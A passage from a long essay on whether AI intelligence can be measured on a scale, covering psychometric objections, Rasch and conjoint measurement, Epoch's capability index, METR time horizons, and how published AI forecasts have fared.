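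The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis model did. This is good evidence against a single ability shared by people and machines, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four. The average test-taker had results on only about six benchmarks, and only 6% of the possible results existed. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes, so the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

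The statistical method also assumes that a strength in one ability can compensate for a weakness in another, which may not be true of real tasks. An AI model that plans very well but can't read charts will fail a job that requires both, however high its average ability. The analysts tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but the program did not converge on a solution.

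### Two readings of the same correlations

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, explain why such findings rarely change anyone's mind. In their terms, realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think it consists of many context-dependent capacities with no common measure. When larger models improve on many benchmarks at once, realists see the models converging on general intelligence, and pluralists see developers getting better at particular benchmarks. Realists expect more scale or better engineering to fix a model's failure at something easy, which pluralists take as a sign that the model is a different kind of system. The two groups also disagree about whether g is a real capacity, as realists believe, or a useful summary that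 may not correspond to anything in the mind.

Both readings fit the correlations, since a single cause, overlapping mechanisms and mutual support can all produce them. Experiments could provide better evidence. Engineers could train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra mathematics in place of some ordinary text, and then test both on law. If mathematical skill supports legal reasoning, the copy with extra mathematics should do better on the law test. If the two skills rose together only because companies kept enlarging their models, it shouldn't do better. Psychologists can't raise identical children this way, so the question may be easier to settle for machines than for people.

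Pluralism also has a difficulty that Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If each way of coping with an environment counts as a kind of intelligence and nobody may rank the kinds, every surviving species is intelligent, and calling one intelligent doesn't distinguish it from the others. The desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would be hopeless in a forest. A pluralist can reasonably say that ants and people are solving different problems, but it is harder to say this of two language models taking the same exam.

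### Michell's objection and the replies

Even if tests measure a single ability, their scores may only rank people by it. A score of 30 out of 40 is a count of correct answers, and counts are on a ratio scale, but the last ten questions may require much more ability than the first ten. In 2000 Michell called psychometrics a pathological science because its practitioners had not tested whether abilities are quantities and had hidden from themselves that this was a hypothesis.

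The most direct reply uses Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement. Suppose success depends on a person's ability plus a problem's easiness. We can compare how often three people solve each of three problems, without assuming a scale for ability or easiness.

| | Problem X | Problem Y | Problem Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Ben | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Cal | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The order looks perfect. Ann beats Ben and Ben beats Cal on every problem, and everyone finds X easiest and Z hardest. But Ann does better on Y than Ben does on X, so

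Ann + Y > Ben + X.

Ben does better on Z than Cal does on Y, so

Ben + Z > Cal + Y.

Adding the two lines and cancelling Ben and Y, which appear on both sides, leaves

Ann + Z > Cal + X.

The table contradicts this, because Ann solves Z 50% of the time and Cal solves X 60% of the time. So no numbers for ability and easiness can add up to these results. The hypothesis Michell wants psychologists to test can fail even when they can't lay two abilities end to end and everyone agrees on the order.

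Real scores contain random errors, so a few contradictions could be chance, and a convincing check requires many results for each person on each problem. Researchers could do this more easily with AI models than with people, since a model can attempt the same problem a thousand times without remembering it. They would also have to check the ordering itself, and Perrier wants AI researchers to establish that a relation such as "at least as capable as" has the right structure before they assign numbers to it. If "more capable" means better on most tests, models can't always be ranked. Suppose three models finish in the order A-B-C on one test, C-A-B on another and B-C-A on a third. Then A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

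Many test designers answer Michell with a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It sets the odds that a person solves a problem at

odds = e^(ability − difficulty).

In the Rasch model, if Ann's ability is one unit above Ben's, her odds of solving a problem are 2.7 times his, whether the problem is easy or hard. Differences in ability then mean the same thing throughout the test, and designers can check whether real answers fit the model. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses the model for its English test for air traffic controllers. The model requires the curve of success against ability to have the same slope for every question. Letting the slopes vary would fit the answers slightly better, but EUROCONTROL keeps them equal because only then can people and questions be measured on a common scale that doesn't depend on which people or questions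 are compared.

Michell argues that the intervals in the Rasch model come from the pattern of people's errors rather than from their ability. The model gets its distances from the fact that people sometimes fail problems below their level and solve problems above it. If a test were so precise that people solved every problem below their ability and none above it, their answers would show only the order of people and problems. It is odd for a scale to lose its intervals when the test becomes more precise.

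The objection isn't decisive, because the pattern of errors might depend on real distances. A better chess player loses to a weaker one less often when the gap between them is larger. But a good fit to the Rasch model also leaves open which scale to use. If the formula works with ability on one scale, it works equally well with e^ability, as long as we divide by e^difficulty instead of subtracting difficulty. The same holds for conjoint measurement, where we can always turn sums into products. The same data therefore support equal steps on one scale and equal ratios on the other.

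### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put AI models on a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and uses a relative of the Rasch model in which slopes may differ. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. In the 2025 version it used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Overlaps between benchmarks connect the scale, so it can compare an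 old model with a new one that never took the same tests.

The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande, and 3% and 65% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The same gain of 1.05 units raises the predicted score by 10 percentage points on one test and 62 on the other, which is why a single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress.

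If slopes can differ, benchmarks no longer have a fixed order of difficulty, because a benchmark with a steep slope can be harder than another for weak models and easier for strong ones. Difficulty is also least certain for the hardest benchmarks, where forecasters most need to know it. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

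Ho and colleagues say that a single number "of course" doesn't fully describe a model, but they defend theirs by how well it predicts time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both figures, then tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the log horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. The single number is therefore useful, although some of the agreement may again come from comparing old models with new ones. It also misses some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one about recognising places in images, where Google's Gemini models did better.

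A summary can also be useful without measuring anything fundamental. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a similar capability number to adjust the price of AI services for their quality, and treats the number as a way to combine a model's characteristics. Its method pulls uncertain estimates towards the typical capability of models that entered the market at the same time. This is reasonable for a price index, but a trend fitted to the estimates would partly reflect that adjustment. Ho and colleagues' method doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise they found in their index doesn't come from such an adjustment.

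Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An index value means little by itself. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142 scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

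The philosopher and physician Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that one can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall" without an interval scale of capability, on which equal steps represent equal differences, and that no such scale exists. He says the steps of Epoch's index come from its modelling assumptions, and that likewise nothing shows that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130.

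### Linear and exponential descriptions of the same progress

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. A player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's has odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, of winning (ignoring draws). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio between two players gives the odds. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing an opponent who started at the same rating and never improves.

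| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 5 | 500 | 17.8 | 95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

The program's Elo rises in a straight line, its odds multiply by 1.78 every year, and its chance of winning levels off. All three describe the same games, so whether progress is linear, exponential or slowing depends on which measure we use. Ord says it is unclear whether progress in chess AI is better described as linear or exponential, so papers that call it merely linear are misleading. Lewis adds that even Elo has a definite meaning only as a measure of beating opponents. Someone whose chance of outscoring another person on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has made two equal gains in Elo, but not necessarily in mathematical ability.

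Epoch's index has the same ambiguity. In Ho and colleagues' formula, replace each capability C with c = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D. The predicted score becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α),

which gives exactly the same predictions for every model on every benchmark. But GPT-4 now has a capability of 5.0 and GPT-5 has 14.2, almost three times as much. A capability that rises by equal amounts on the original scale multiplies by equal factors on the new one, and no benchmark score can show which scale is right.

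In chess, the ratio of two players' strengths is their odds in an actual game, so it has a meaning outside the formula. The ratio of GPT-5's capability to GPT-4's, however, depends on the choice to fix WinoGrande's slope at 1. If Ho and colleagues had fixed it at 2, GPT-5 would be only 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4 on the resulting scale.

Time horizons, a second measure of the same two models, make the choice more concrete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates them by timing skilled people on tasks and giving the same tasks to models. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

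| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 150.0 | Up 24.2 points |
| Ho and colleagues' original scale | 1.60 | 2.65 | Up 1.05 units |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 times as long |

The index rose by about 10 points a year, while the horizon doubled about six times, or once every five months. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but this barely affects the contrast. A newspaper could accurately report steady progress using the index or explosive growth using the horizon.

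A percentage rise in the index isn't meaningful, because the zero points of its published and original scales are arbitrary. The same rise is 19% on the published scale and 66% on the original one. The 61-fold rise in the horizon is meaningful because the horizon is measured in minutes, which have a true zero.

The two measures differ in shape mostly because METR and Epoch report them differently. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes, much as Epoch does, but uses the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. It then converts the result back into minutes, so its published figure is the exponential of a number similar to the one Epoch reports. When Epoch launched its index, it found that about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, a doubling corresponded to about 4 points.

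This doesn't make the horizon a measure of how much intelligence a system has. A task that takes a person two hours isn't necessarily twice as hard as one that takes an hour, since it might be the same work done twice. Ord compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a machine goes from one mistake in 100 steps to one in 1,000 and then one in 10,000, its average run between mistakes grows tenfold each time, while its reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. Ord says an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

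Some claims about growth remain true when the scale changes. Ord considers a quantity that rises without limit before some fixed date, as mathematical models of an intelligence explosion often predict. Its logarithm also rises without limit before that date, so taking logarithms can't turn such an explosion into ordinary growth. A claim that growth is faster than exponential may not remain true, because the logarithm may grow only exponentially. Even the prediction of unlimited growth depends on the measure when one scale has a ceiling, as reliability does at 100% and Legg and Hutter's measure does at 1.

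### What a claim about growth has to specify

The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially is incomplete until someone says what is growing. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes this demand of people who expect self-improving AI to far surpass humans. Following earlier writers, he says that they have to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate. They also have to say whether they mean relative or absolute growth. Going from 1 to 2 units is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth is constant in relative terms and accelerating in absolute terms.

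Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense, but he does not extend that assumption to very large increases in it. The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He says anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligent" means here and why intelligence of that kind should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design better machines.

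The second demand is harder to meet. Transistors and minutes of human working time are easy to count, but a named quantity is of little use to the argument if nothing important depends on it. A 61-fold rise in the time horizon doesn't show that GPT-5 was 61 times as good as GPT-4 at designing AI.

Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power is weaker. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results were in Elo, so by Ord's argument the same gains were exponential in the odds of winning. To conclude that the growth was really linear, Thorstad would need a reason to prefer Elo, and his opponents would need one to prefer odds. He would also need to defend the scales used in his other examples. He also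 wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that showed consistent exponential growth. METR's horizon, published a year later, is at least a candidate, though it still has to meet his second demand.

Claims about superintelligence differ in the scale they need, and many need less than a claim of exponential growth does. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Apart from the word "far", this requires only a ranking for each activity. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. This compares two gaps, which requires an interval scale. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel wanted intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level, which requires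 a ratio scale, and nobody has one for intelligence.

Economists who model AI improving itself often use a quantity that is easier to define than intelligence. Ord describes models that assume an AI can already do research as well as a person, and then track how efficiently it uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers. "Doubling" has a clear meaning here, but as Ord points out, such models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. They can be used to calculate how many researchers there would be, but not whether any of them could have an idea that no human researcher would have had.

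## How extrapolations of AI progress have turned out

We can now compare many published predictions about AI with what happened. Most predicted something narrower than intelligence, such as a loss, a test score or the length of task a system can complete, so they could be right even if intelligence can't be measured on a scale. Forecasts of loss, like the one behind Chinchilla, have a fairly good record, but forecasting what a model will be able to do requires the further step of relating its loss to its abilities.

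### From loss to ability

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predictions that its researchers made before the model finished training. They fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. They also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often it would solve the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test. Most of these predictions were accurate too, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest exercises.

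The researchers left out the 15 hardest exercises. A small model that almost never solves a problem gives a forecaster very little to extrapolate from. OpenAI also said that some abilities were still hard to predict. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Jason Wei and colleagues had collected similar surprises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. GPT-3's score on an arithmetic test, for example, stayed near zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

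Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a model might get credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improvement on arithmetic looks steady when researchers count correct digits, but when they count only fully correct answers, they see almost none and then a leap. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two harsh scoring rules. They also used a harsh enough scoring rule to make image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

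This explains many jumps well, and it gives forecasters something smoother to extrapolate. But a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and people usually care about the whole answer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also concludes from later work that carefully chosen scores make the results less irregular but can't make them all regular.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often ability improves smoothly as loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks another team had used and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, went up and down, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another,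 but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and on three of them the groups' results followed different trends. On a test of common sense, one group's models improved smoothly while the other's rose and fell, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% describes one set of tasks and models and isn't an estimate for tasks in general, but it does show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth relation without checking.

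*Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they were trained on the same data. Norton would expect something like this, since a fact about the training data justifies the inference. But forecasters most want to use the relation to predict the next generation of models, and companies change their data between generations. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

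### How METR measures a time horizon

A forecaster can also ignore loss and extrapolate performance itself. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon for this purpose. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest took 30 hours. Picking out a file by its name, for example, took 3 seconds. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and METR took the average time of the successful ones as the length of each task. The researchers then gave each AI model about eight tries at every task and fitted the curve

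chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86. The model then succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 64% of half-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that this range left out most of the uncertainty, which came from possible changes to the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

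After expanding the set to 228 tasks, METR published revised measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
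| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The last two rows cover the same period. One shows tenfold growth and the other seventeenfold, mainly because they use different tasks, though the two sets of models also differ slightly. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

We can test the original forecast by applying the 207-day doubling time to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which was about an hour in February 2025. METR's January table gives the results for the next two models, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

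| Model | Forecast from the 207-day trend | METR's estimate | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon kept rising, but the forecast was too low by a factor of two to four. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might be speeding up, and in an alternative forecast based only on data from 2024 and 2025, they predicted that the horizon could reach one month as early as 2027.

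The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR was running out of suitable tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need both tasks it completes and tasks it fails. Only 31 tasks in the new set take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

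In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 207-day trend would not have reached 40 hours until early 2028. Faisal's account is second-hand, and METR estimated the lengths of the longer tasks, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the trend.

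### Criticisms of the trend, and METR's replies

Some critics doubt that the horizons measured for individual models are precise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train its models to do them, perhaps without meaning to.

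Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, conceded much of this in a note that METR (2026) published in January. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the task lengths might justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

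Kwa argues that the trend is much more certain than any point on it. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors hardly change the slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive less than two years later than forecast, assuming the 207-day doubling time. This defence works well against errors that affect all tasks alike, but less well against errors in the long tasks alone. Kwa acknowledges a colleague's point that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 because the times for most of the long tasks are estimates.

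A more basic criticism is that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the tasks but calls the premise that human time measures their difficulty for AI flawed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this premise on METR's data by letting difficulty rise with human time along any increasing curve instead of a straight line. Longer tasks were harder for AI over the whole range, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

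Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR estimates each horizon without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to rise steadily over time. But they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relation between time and difficulty as the current ones. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above 30 hours, the horizon could jump without much improvement in the models.

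Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues had already listed many ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, a computer can mark every task automatically, and no task requires working with anyone else. They rated the longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but were improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, so the measured length of a task depends heavily on who does it.

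Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes. For this reason, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to people who took the 2025 trend to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years.

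### The sceptics of 2022

In his debate with Aaronson, Pinker said that machines would not surpass human drivers for "years if not decades". Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. The wait was a few years, which Pinker's wording allowed, and there are still no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any weather. Aaronson's more hopeful view was closer, and in the July 2022 exchange he had singled out a taxi service in one carefully mapped city as the surest case. But Pinker also said that success in driving came from engineering directed at driving and not from a machine with a high IQ, which still fairly describes how Waymo succeeded.

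In the June exchange, Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. He was describing the present, but his reason was that such programs aren't built to represent what a writer intends, which implied that people wouldn't use later ones either. Within a year, Google and Microsoft were adding drafting tools based on language models to their email programs. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case supports Pinker's low opinion of the software, but not his explanation of why people wouldn't use it.

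Pinker also doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Many particular blunders have disappeared. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts at METR's tasks and found that a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Its failures came on harder tasks, so these counts don't show that o1 was less persistent than GPT-4, but they do suggest that other mistakes replace the old ones.

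Pinker's doubt was about enlarging models, but companies have also trained recent models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and given them time to reason and software tools to use. The disappearance of the old blunders therefore shows that language models weren't bound to make them, but it doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

### Forecasts that ran too fast and too slow

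The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in the same summer as the debate, with participants including AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on a newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

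Even people who work with the trend have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee revisits their forecasts for 2026, which they made when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The earlier trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making the forecasts, the employee considered the ones for software much too conservative.

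*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

Later evidence is harder to score. In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), considers this several months ahead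 of the *AI 2027* timeline.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of work inside AI companies to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. At OpenAI, AI achieved an 80% success rate on real research tasks only when they took a person about 16 minutes or less, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about 9 minutes. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates these task lengths more than a hundredfold, and that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. He also notes that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

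Both verdicts may be correct, because Zvi compares rates of research progress and Naam compares task lengths. But Naam probably overstates the gap. He finds that the horizons expected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones. If OpenAI's researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast on their own projects as METR's contractors were, the gap shrinks to about two to seven times. Even a gap of that size is enough to mislead anyone who takes a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over.

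### Uneven ability

The gap between partial and reliable success is among the critics' best evidence. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simple model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's length, which would make the 80% horizon about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The larger measured gap suggests that tasks can be hard for reasons besides length, and that models fail some quite short ones.

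METR's more detailed results support this. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across models. If only task length and a model's general ability mattered, a model's repeated tries at a task should all have had the same result in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%. A system with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some two-hour tasks but not others, much as one would expect from Pinker's gadgets.

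AI agents are also uneven at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. People spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, and the best gained about 1.5%. AI was better value than people only on budgets of at most $3,300.

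Some of METR's November tasks required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are much less favorable to the critics. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026 to measure whether AI can learn things it hasn't been trained on. A system has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score was 0.5% at launch, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, which GPT-6 Astra achieved using the foundation's standard software.

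Astra scored 99.9% with other software, which includes OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only this figure. The difference between two runs of the same model supports Barack and Jaegle's view that a skill belongs to an agent together with its context. Even the lower score, though, is a very large gain in six months on games designed to defeat memorisation, and nobody could have extrapolated that gain from a score of 0.5%. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but applying what one learns from similar games to new ones is part of what people mean by intelligence.

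### What a correct trend forecast shows

If METR's time horizon reaches a month on schedule, the measured trend will have continued, but that won't show that intelligence is a quantity, because several different causes would produce the same trend. A single general ability might be growing, developers might be improving many separate skills at once, or companies might be training models mainly on problems that a computer can mark, which is also the kind METR has mostly used.

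*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits the horizon trend to earlier models and compares the line with later ones, but says that this check "cannot validate the future path". The check can show whether the trend has held so far, but it can't explain why.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need trends on tasks unlike those companies train on. If one general ability is growing, models should improve on judgement tasks at about the same rate as on software tasks, even if they start out much worse at them. If training on checkable problems is responsible, the gap between the two kinds of task should widen. Results on Kwa and colleagues' messy tasks fit the first prediction, while OpenAI's internal record, as Naam reads it, fits the second. METR's judgement tasks are too new to show a trend, but METR can test the next generation of models on them.
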